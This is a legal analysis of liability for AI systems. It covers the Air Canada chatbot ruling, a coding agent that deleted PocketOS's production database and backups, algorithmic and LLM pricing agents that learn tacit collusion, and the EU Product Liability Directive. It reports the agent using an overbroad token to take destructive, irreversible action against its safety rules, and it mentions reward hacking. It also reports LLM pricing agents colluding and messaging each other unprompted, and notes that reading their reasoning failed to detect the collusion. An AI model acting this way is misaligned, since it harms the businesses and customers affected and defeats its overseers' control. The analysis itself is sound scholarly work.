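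Article 8 applies unless the parties agree otherwise, and businesses may do better to settle the matter in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard clauses for this, which build on the Model Law. The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers that proposes legal reforms, had not adopted this working draft by May 2026.

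### Air Canada's chatbot

Software can also cost a company money without making a contract. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare afterwards, within 90 days. The airline's real policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the ticket, and Air Canada refused the refund.

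Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Moffatt claimed C$880 from Air Canada at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

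In February 2024, the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. The damages were $650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Interest and fees brought the total to about $812.

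The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other law academics, Hedley (2024) found the tribunal's analysis in this case rather superficial. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) treats the decision as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada had not explained how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether a company is liable when a thoroughly tested chatbot still gives a wrong answer. Such a company might have a defence to a negligence claim.

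Moffatt's loss was purely financial. The law usually limits claims for such losses, but it makes an exception for careless statements if the speaker has a special relationship with the listener and the listener reasonably relies on the statement. An airline advising its own customer about fares fits this exception well. A coding agent that deletes a database makes no statement for anyone to rely on, so its victims can't easily use the exception.

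### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small American company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the task was routine and set in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent deleted the real database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), Crane blames "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", meaning Cursor and the cloud host, Railway.

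The agent had found an access token, a password used by software, in a file. PocketOS had created it for routine work on web domains, but the token gave access to the whole Railway account. The agent used it to send Railway a single command to delete the storage volume that held the database, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The backups were stored in the same volume, so they were deleted too. Crane complains that Railway had buried this fact in its documentation, and writes that PocketOS would never have kept the token if it had known what the token could do.

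The disruption at PocketOS lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Crane spent the weekend helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday evening, Railway's chief executive restored the data in about an hour from separate disaster backups. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that three months of data were still missing. But in Railway's reply, a blog post, Abdelwahab states that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also treats the recovery as complete. The report of a three-month gap probably refers to the old backup that PocketOS had before Railway restored the data.

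When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a column about software disasters, objects that this was not testimony, because a model asked to explain a failure will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. A court should also be cautious. The list may help to show which instructions the agent had received, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted than reasoning recorded before the act, such as the passages that LASST cites against OpenAI.

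### Three suppliers and two barriers

No lawsuit by PocketOS appears in these accounts, but it could consider claims against all three suppliers.

| Supplier | What PocketOS could allege | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, the tool maker | The tool let an agent run a destructive command without asking the user | PocketOS gave the agent access to files that contained a powerful token |
| Anthropic, the model developer | The model ignored written safety rules | Models make errors, and the tool and its user decide what a model can reach |
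| Railway, the cloud host | One command could delete a volume and its backups at once, with no way to undo it | The command came with a valid token, and the system did what its documentation described |

Railway looks the most exposed to liability. It already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. According to Tom's Hardware, the company's blog post appears to admit some culpability. Abdelwahab argues that customers' automated scripts had long relied on commands running immediately, and that the agent got the same response as any script would have. That explains why commands ran immediately, but not why a reversible deletion would have been worse for those scripts.

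Any supplier could also blame PocketOS. The Daily WTF compares powerful tools to a table saw, which is safe if the user takes care, and argues that customers should restrict their tokens and store them securely. A court that agreed would normally reduce the damages. California's section 1714.46 does not bar this argument.

PocketOS might recover very little even with a strong case, because business software usually comes with terms that disclaim most promises about quality, exclude certain losses and cap liability for the rest. As an invented example, suppose PocketOS lost $65,000 in business and $15,000 in staff time, and paid a supplier $500 a month. If the terms exclude lost business, $15,000 remains. If they also cap liability at twelve months' fees, PocketOS gets at most $6,000 unless one of the exceptions below applies.

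Courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, on the theory that the price reflects them. A supplier liable for the loss of any customer's whole business would have to charge far more than $500 a month, and the customer can buy insurance or keep better backups. The argument is reasonable, but a small company usually clicks "accept" without negotiating, and it can't easily judge how likely an agent is to delete its data.

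Courts do not always enforce liability clauses. English law enforces many standard terms only if they are reasonable. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that an alarm company could not rely on its liability clauses if it had been grossly negligent. One of its dispatchers had ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper. But gross negligence means something close to recklessness, and a design that customers' scripts had used for years probably falls short of it. The next host to allow instant, permanent deletion will find it harder to argue that its design was not grossly negligent.

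A cap protects only the companies that are parties to the contract or that the contract names. PocketOS reached Anthropic's model through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic. If so, it would have to sue in tort, where the *economic loss rule* limits claims for purely financial loss. A customer that does have a contract faces the cap, and often the economic loss rule too if it sues in tort to avoid the cap. Together, the cap and the rule leave victims few ways to recover their losses.

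The court in *Ultramares* justified this rule by the fear of endless claims. Courts give a different reason when the claimant bought a defective product. In *East River v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on four supertankers had damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court refused to allow a tort claim for the repairs and lost income. The court reasoned that a product that merely fails to work is a matter for warranties and contracts, and that contract law would otherwise "drown in a sea of tort".

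*East River* does not bar a claim if the product damages *other* property. PocketOS's database was not part of Cursor or Claude, so the claim may depend on whether data is property that can be damaged. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona held that a company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped its computers' settings. Three years later, a California appeals court held that a business had lost only information when an operator's mistake crashed its database. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts destroyed data as damage unless the data was used for professional purposes, which would exclude PocketOS.

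The car rental businesses are in a worse position. Their contract is with PocketOS, which may also have capped its liability and has far less money than its suppliers. They have no contract with those suppliers, and they lost bookings rather than property, which usually rules out a negligence claim. California sometimes makes an exception. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), its Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose slow work had made it lose business, although the contractor was working for the airport's owner. But that contractor was renovating the restaurant itself and could see exactly whom a delay would hurt. In 2019 the same court rejected claims by businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A claim against Anthropic by a car rental firm it has never heard of looks much more like the gas leak claims.

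### What an agent is told and what it can do

PocketOS had told its agent not to do this sort of thing. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* draws the lesson that "a prompt asks; architecture enforces". Instructions only change how likely an agent is to take an action that its permissions allow. If the token had covered only web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the database, however it interpreted its safety rules.

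The distinction affects negligence. METR's trials had already shown that a written rule can make no difference to reward hacking. A deployer whose only precaution is a paragraph of instructions has therefore done little to reduce the probability of harm, although restricting a token takes little effort. The exception would be a deployer who reasonably believed the token was already restricted, which is what Crane says happened.

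The distinction also works against the deployer in contract law. The haulier can see that the agent has a customer account and a working payment card, but can't see the manager's instructions. Private instructions to a human agent don't usually protect the principal from someone who reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority. Software is not an agent in that legal sense, but a court could reason similarly. A spending limit that the bank enforces would protect the restaurant group better than telling the agent to be careful.

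Limits also have drawbacks. An agent that can't delete anything can't clean up a test system, and a person who must approve every step soon approves without reading. Making mistakes reversible avoids many of these problems. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week after the incident that volumes deleted by software would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. The change protects every customer, including those who leave tokens in the wrong place, and nobody has to predict what an agent will do. But some acts can't be undone, such as copying a stranger's private files.

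Railway made the change without a lawsuit. People who think existing law is enough can fairly cite this, since a company that wants to keep its customers has reasons to fix its product even if its terms cap what it owes them. The car rental businesses had less influence because they were not Railway's customers, and many had probably never heard of it.

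## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

In *Quoine*, a programmer had typed in the strange price. Pricing programs can also arrive by trial and error at a high price that nobody chose, and then keep charging it. If two hauliers each let such a program set their rates, they could overcharge the restaurant group on every truck, even though nobody at either company had planned it or spoken to the other.

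Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high by reacting to each other, without any agreement. Competition law punishes price agreements severely but mostly leaves tacit collusion alone, partly because people find it hard to sustain without talking. Software may be better at it, and software already sets many prices. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing.

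### Two programs in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Two simulated firms sell similar but not identical products, which cost $1 each to make. In every period, each firm's program simultaneously picks one of 15 prices, and customers buy from one firm, the other or neither. The programs start with no information about the market and cannot communicate. They are programmed only to maximize long-run profit.

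Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more in that period by changing its price while the other firm keeps its price the same. At the monopoly price, the two firms' combined profit is as large as possible. The table gives both, calculated from the settings that Calvano and colleagues used, scaled up to 1,000 customers. For a firm charging *p*, let *w* = exp(4 × (2 − *p*)). Firm 1's share of the customers is then *w*₁ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 1), and firm 2's is *w*₂ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 1). The 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

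| Price that both firms charge | Customers per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| $1.473 (competitive) | 471 | $223 |
| $1.780 | 414 | $323 |
| $1.925 (monopoly) | 365 | $337.50 |

Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the *profit gain*, which is 0% under competition and 100% at the monopoly price:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

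The programs often settled on a price of $1.78, which gives a profit gain of (323 − 223) ÷ (337.50 − 223), or about 87%. At that price, customers pay about 21% more than under competition.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every price it can charge. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds a number, *Q*, which estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates one cell:

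new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × best *Q*(*s′*)]

- *s* is the situation the program was in, and *a* is the price it charged.
- *π* is the profit it earned in that period.
- *s′* is the new situation, and best *Q*(*s′*) is the highest number in that row.
- *δ* is the weight on the future. It was 0.95 here, so a dollar next period counts as 95 cents now.
- *α* is the learning rate, or how far one new experience changes the old estimate. The main experiment used 0.15.

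Suppose both firms charged $1.78 last period. Earning $323 in every period from now on is worth 323 ÷ 0.05 = 6,460, and suppose that the program's table correctly shows this number for staying at $1.78. For a cut to $1.62, the table shows 6,500, so the program cuts. It takes customers from its rival and earns $355. But in earlier rounds a cut like this led to a price war, so the best number in the row for the new situation is only 6,150. The estimate for cutting becomes

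0.85 × 6,500 + 0.15 × (355 + 0.95 × 6,150) ≈ 6,455.

This is less than 6,460, so the next time both firms have charged $1.78, the program will not change its price. The three estimates of 6,500, 6,150 and 6,455 are invented, but the program does learn through small corrections of this kind, and nobody has told it that a rival exists.

At first, each program picks prices at random, because if it always chose the price with the highest number, it would never learn the effects of the other prices. The random picks become rarer over time. After a million periods in the main experiment, they made up about 2% of each program's choices.

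Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings, and nearly all settled into a stable pattern. Across 10,000 combinations, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. Early laboratory studies with human sellers found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four. However, some later studies found that people did about as well as these pricing algorithms.

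### Punishment, or a failure to learn

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might just have failed to learn that undercutting competitors is profitable. A firm would soon replace a program that was missing those profits, but it has no reason to replace one whose high price is the most profitable choice available.

Calvano and colleagues first tested cases where collusion could not work. Programs with no memory of past prices can't respond to a rival's price cut, and their profit gain was only slightly above the competitive level. The gain also fell to 16% when the weight placed on future profits dropped from 0.95 to 0.35. The same kind of program therefore learned to compete, at least roughly, when competing was the only sensible strategy.

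They then let two programs settle on high prices and forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its price, typically from $1.78 to about $1.54. In the market above, the program that undercut gains $32 in the first period. If both then charge $1.54, each earns about $250 in the second period, which is $73 less than before the forced cut. Prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases.

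After a small price cut started a price war, both programs charged even less than the cut price. This makes sense as a punishment, whereas a system that was only returning to its stable price would not do it. Economists usually define collusion by this pattern of rewards and punishments, and by that definition the result is convincing evidence of collusion.

Critics reply that the programs may still have explored too little. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration. It also proves that Q-learning firms can get stuck at high prices when experimentation stops, because they never learn the value of undercutting. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which programs that explored enough did not collude. But Calvano and colleagues found that profit gains tended to be larger,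 up to a point, when the programs had explored for longer. If the high prices came only from too little exploration, more exploration should have lowered them.

Part of this dispute is about which programs people test. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to other economists, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguish random from mechanical exploration and argue that programs that explore randomly learn genuine collusion. Both sides may be right about the programs they test.

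Other programs reach high prices without punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies a much simpler method, in which a firm estimates how demand depends on price and then charges the price that looks most profitable. This can lead to high prices when the estimate leaves out the rival's price. If both firms raise their prices together, each loses few customers, so each program's estimate understates how strongly customers respond to price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also finds high prices among broad families of reasonable algorithms that make no threats. Customers pay too much with or without punishment, but a legal test that looks for punishment would catch only some of the programs that overcharge them.

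### German petrol stations

Researchers can examine what pricing programs have learned in a simulation, but in real markets they usually don't even know which sellers use them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied Germany's retail petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing that suggested it had started using the software. Most of these changes happened around 2017, which makes the method more believable.

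Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, which made its effect harder to measure. An ambitious manager might both buy the software and run a more profitable station, even if the software did not raise profits. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because a decision made for a whole brand is less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

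Adopting the pricing software raised profit margins, but only at stations with competitors nearby. If margins had risen just because the software was better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted it. Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. These are early estimates, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

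This is the strongest evidence that pricing software can weaken competition outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the programs *learned* to collude, because nobody outside the companies could inspect them, and neighbouring stations may have bought the same product. Clark and Ershov, two of the economists who did the study, conclude only that the software "may have softened competition".

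### Will it happen in other markets?

*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rated the original Q-learning result as only "weak positive" evidence. One reason for doubt is that the programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would be several years if each period lasted a few minutes, although prices started to rise much earlier. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below 85% in less than a tenth of the original training time.

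Real markets also differ from the experiments. When an experiment had a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and some price cuts became profitable. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms use different models, private instructions and different information. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that many firms price with Q-learning.

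Language models weaken the objection about speed. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran the first experiments with pricing agents built on these models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that earlier programs needed long training and competitors might exploit them, so the three researchers asked whether systems without these weaknesses would also collude.

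In one experiment, two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market much like the one above. Each agent received the history of prices and profits, the notes it had written for itself, and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. Nothing in the instruction suggested cooperating with the rival. Within 300 periods, the agents were charging well above the competitive price. When a second version of the instruction added that lower prices usually sell more units, the agents charged less, but still more than the competitive price. Agents with the first instruction also wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars.

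Later experiments had similar results. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three firms. They found that prices were above the competitive level and that reading the models' written reasoning was not a sufficient safeguard against collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model firms sold several goods and, without communicating directly, divided the markets by each specialising in some of the goods.

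These are still simple markets with few sellers. The results make it plausible that two or three online sellers using capable pricing agents could end up with high prices fairly quickly, but they provide little evidence about a market with twenty sellers, or one where a buyer as large as the restaurant group negotiates its own rates.

### Two programs and no agreement

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts interpret all three words to require an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit repeated the usual descriptions of such an agreement, such as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Firms do not break this law merely by charging similar prices, because each may be acting in its own interest.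 In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

A claimant can prove an agreement indirectly, through parallel prices combined with what courts call *plus factors*. These include a motive to fix prices, conduct that would make no sense for a firm in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. Two hauliers with separate pricing programs would have the motive, as almost any seller does. Their refusal to undercut each other might look odd in a competitive market, but each could show that a price cut would have started a price war and lost it money. There would be no meetings or messages to suggest a traditional conspiracy.

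Paul Ohm's exercise of replacing the AI agent with an employee made OpenAI look guilty of hacking, but here it favors the companies. If each program were a sales manager who watched the other company's public prices and decided not to start a price war, the managers would have done nothing illegal. Unlike hacking, tacit collusion is lawful in itself, so proving that a manager knew about it would not help the customer.

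Contract law doesn't fill the gap. When pricing programs only read each other's public prices, there is no offer and acceptance, and so no contract.

The answer could change if the programs sent each other messages. Language models can do this, and OpenAI's agents did it in May without being asked. Two sales managers who wrote to each other about keeping prices high would be running a cartel. If the companies' AI agents did so instead, a court would have to decide whether companies that knew nothing of the messages had made an agreement. The hacking cases raise the same problem of attributing a state of mind. A company that read the messages and let its agent continue would be in a much worse position.

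European Union law is somewhat wider, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice defined these practices as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they have not promised each other anything.

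In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system, and its operator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts. The EU Court of Justice held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless it had, for example, publicly distanced itself or reported the matter. American courts would probably have wanted more evidence of an agreement.

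But a concerted practice still needs some direct or indirect contact between the firms. The court has repeatedly accepted that a business may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. In a 1993 wood pulp case, it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Programs that each learn independently, using public prices, provide another explanation, so the wider European rule probably doesn't cover them either.

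### Shared software is easier to reach

Most American lawsuits over pricing algorithms concern a different arrangement, in which competing firms use the same supplier's software. A supplier that collects confidential data from several competitors and recommends prices to all of them can do much of what a cartel organiser does. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. The claimant must also prove a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors.

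Two cases about hotels and the same supplier, Cendyn, have had different outcomes. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim by guests of Las Vegas hotels. It held that competitors had not restrained trade by independently buying licences for the same pricing software. The court considered only the licences because the guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, as Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) notes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

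In July 2026, the Third Circuit let guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels proceed with their claim. It was the first federal appeals court to allow an algorithmic price-fixing case past this stage, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The guests alleged that the hotels continuously sent private price and occupancy data to Cendyn's software, knew that their competitors did the same, and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. An empty room is especially costly to a casino because the missing guest doesn't gamble, so raising prices while rooms stood empty looked like a plus factor. A Cendyn executive had also allegedly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The court had to assume that these allegations were true, and the guests must still prove them.

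According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a consensus is emerging that a claim can survive if the algorithm used a common pool of competitors' private data, but fails otherwise. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that *Gibson* would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny although experts agree that it can raise prices. The International Center for Law & Economics, supporting the hotels, argues that automating a lawful business practice does not make it unlawful. That principle seems right, but sending private data to a common pool would be suspicious even if competitors did it through a human consultant.

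The US Justice Department has also focused on data. In 2024 it sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from training its models on private rental data less than 12 months old. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department has since proposed a settlement with another large landlord, and that several states are still suing RealPage and three landlords. Daniel Glad, a department official, advised companies in September to "know what data go in" to their pricing tools and where the outputs go. The two hauliers could follow this advice and find nothing wrong, because each program uses only its own company's records and its rival's public prices.

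California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes further than federal law in some respects. It forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. A common pricing algorithm is one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, which apparently can be public. The law also lets claimants start a conspiracy case with less detailed allegations. If both hauliers bought the same product, they might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but the restaurant group would still need to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

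| Rule | Competitors pool private data in shared software | Programs learn separately from public prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Illegal if the claimant proves an agreement | Lawful without an agreement |
| EU law on concerted practices | Illegal if the firms knowingly coordinate through the software | Probably lawful without any contact |
| California's AB 325 | Illegal if there is a conspiracy or coercion | Not covered if each firm has its own program |

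Two other rules don't require an agreement. The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition". In the 1980s it used this power against four makers of petrol additives whose separate business practices made it easier to keep prices in line. An appeals court overturned its order in 1984 because the FTC had shown neither an anticompetitive purpose nor the lack of a legitimate business reason. A firm that bought its pricing program to save staff time could also claim a legitimate business reason.

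The EU can also treat several firms as jointly dominant in a market. *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports that new European Commission guidelines accept shared pricing algorithms as support for a finding of joint dominance. But dominance is legal unless the firms abuse it, and these guidelines concern abuses that exclude competitors, whereas tacit collusion mostly harms customers.

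### Testing programs by how they behave

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain kinds of pricing program rather than require evidence of an agreement between programs. A program would be illegal if it kept prices high by rewarding a rival's high price and punishing a price cut. Authorities could test a program by feeding it different prices and recording its responses.

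Calvano and colleagues similarly suggest that competition authorities and courts could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of its industry. They could rerun the software's last three years with one price changed, which is impossible with a human sales manager. Authorities have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they feared punishing firms that were only competing. Better evidence would reduce that risk.

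An obvious test is to force a price cut, as in the experiment, by lowering one haulier's price for a day and watching how the other's program responds. A cut in response proves little, since competitive firms also lower their prices when rivals do. A price that drops below the original cut and then returns to a high level within a week is much harder to explain as competition.

However, such a test could easily miss collusion. Trained programs lost most of their profit gain when they met new partners, so a program that colludes with one rival may look harmless against a simulated one. The authority would need both firms' programs in the state they had reached in the market. With language models it would also need the exact instructions, because adding one sentence changed the prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. Testing could also lead the authority to condemn the wrong firms.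 Calvano and colleagues did not study lasting changes in a single firm's costs, and they concede that such changes would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a price cut was cheating or a response to lower costs.

In 2024, Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed another kind of audit, which uses a seller's own records. It tests whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In their worked example, a firm earned $323 by charging $1.78 but could have earned $355 by charging $1.62, so its program would fail. The audit does not require evidence of punishment, and it can catch a program that never learned to undercut.

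But a village shopkeeper who keeps prices up because the shop across the road would match any cut would fail the same audit, even though this behavior is sensible and legal. The legal scholar Donald Turner raised this objection to punishing tacit collusion in 1962, arguing that a court can't reasonably order a business to ignore how its rivals will react. A stricter rule for software therefore needs a justification. The best one is probably that programs can watch every rival all day and respond within minutes, which makes high prices easier to sustain than they were for the shopkeeper. The German evidence supports this, but it comes from one industry.

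Software at least makes a court order more practical. Alexander MacKay and Samuel Weinstein have proposed barring pricing algorithms from using rivals' prices. This might work, since Calvano and colleagues got near-competitive prices from programs without memory. However, the programs in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* charged too much because they ignored their rivals. A ban would also stop shops from automatically matching a competitor's lower price.

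The penalty could also depend on what the firm knew. A haulier that bought an ordinary pricing product had no easy way to discover that it would collude, so heavy damages for the first failed test would be hard to justify. An authority could first order the haulier to change or retrain the program, and seek damages only if the haulier kept using the old one. The restaurant group would then get lower prices in future, but would not recover what it had already overpaid.

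## The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

Product liability does not depend on what anyone knew, intended or agreed, which are the hardest things to prove when an AI agent causes harm. Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for damage that their defective products cause, however careful they were. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this liability to software, including AI. It will help a private person whose agent deletes family photos but does almost nothing for a company whose servers an agent breaks into.

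The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the old rules cover only products sold before that day, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

### Software becomes a product

The 1985 directive defined products as movable things, plus electricity. Lawyers argued for decades about whether this included software, especially software that customers use online. The EU's Court of Justice settled a related question in *VI v Krone* (2021), holding that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader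 who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. According to one of its recitals, which guide courts in interpreting the articles but are not rules themselves, this includes AI systems and applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or on the maker's servers. A European maker therefore can't argue that its online agent is a service rather than a product, as an American maker still might.

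Under the recitals, information is still not a product, so a chatbot that only gives bad advice may fall outside the Directive, although courts will have to decide that. An agent that deletes files is easier to bring within the Directive because running the software causes the damage. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software shared non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that software.

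The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament was then scheduled to vote on 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and a press release the next day, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the law had passed. Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

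The delay matters because a person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until national law adopts it. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 1994, in a case about a woman's attempt to cancel a correspondence course. After the deadline, Austrian courts must interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and a victim who still loses out could sue the Austrian state. Both routes are slower and less certain than a claim against the software's maker.

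### Safety, updates and learning

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is the expectation of the public at large, not of the particular buyer. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, and under the recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects". A notice that an AI agent can make mistakes will therefore give its manufacturer little protection.

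The old rules let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product left its hands. That defence suits products that don't change much after sale, such as kettles, but a software company can change an agent every week. The new Directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer is also liable for defects caused by its software, by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update makes an agent more likely to delete data, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the version it originally sold was harmless.

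Courts must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. Under the recitals, an AI system that learning has substantially changed counts as a new product from that moment, which restarts the ten-year period for bringing claims. By the same reasoning, the new rules might cover an agent first sold in 2025 if an update in 2027 changes it substantially.

### Whether an unpredicted act is a defect

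One recital would keep "a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" liable if that behaviour causes harm. A court is unlikely to apply this literally and hold the manufacturer liable for every unexpected harm, because a recital can't override Article 7, which still requires that the product lack the safety people may expect. On a narrower reading, unpredictability doesn't excuse the manufacturer, but it isn't a defect by itself. Abungu wants American courts to take much the same position on foreseeability.

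The claimant therefore needs something to compare the agent's act with, and the obvious choice is a human doing the same job. A human assistant asked to remove duplicate photos would not delete the only copy. But suppose that agents delete the wrong files once in 100,000 tasks and human assistants do so once in 10,000. The agent looks free of defects if the court compares their overall records, since it makes this kind of mistake a tenth as often, but it looks defective if the court considers only this one mistake, because hardly any person would have made it.

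A claimant could also point to a rival's agent that asks before it deletes anything, which is useful evidence of what the public has come to expect. Under Article 7, however, a product isn't defective solely because a better one, including the maker's own improved version, exists or comes out later.

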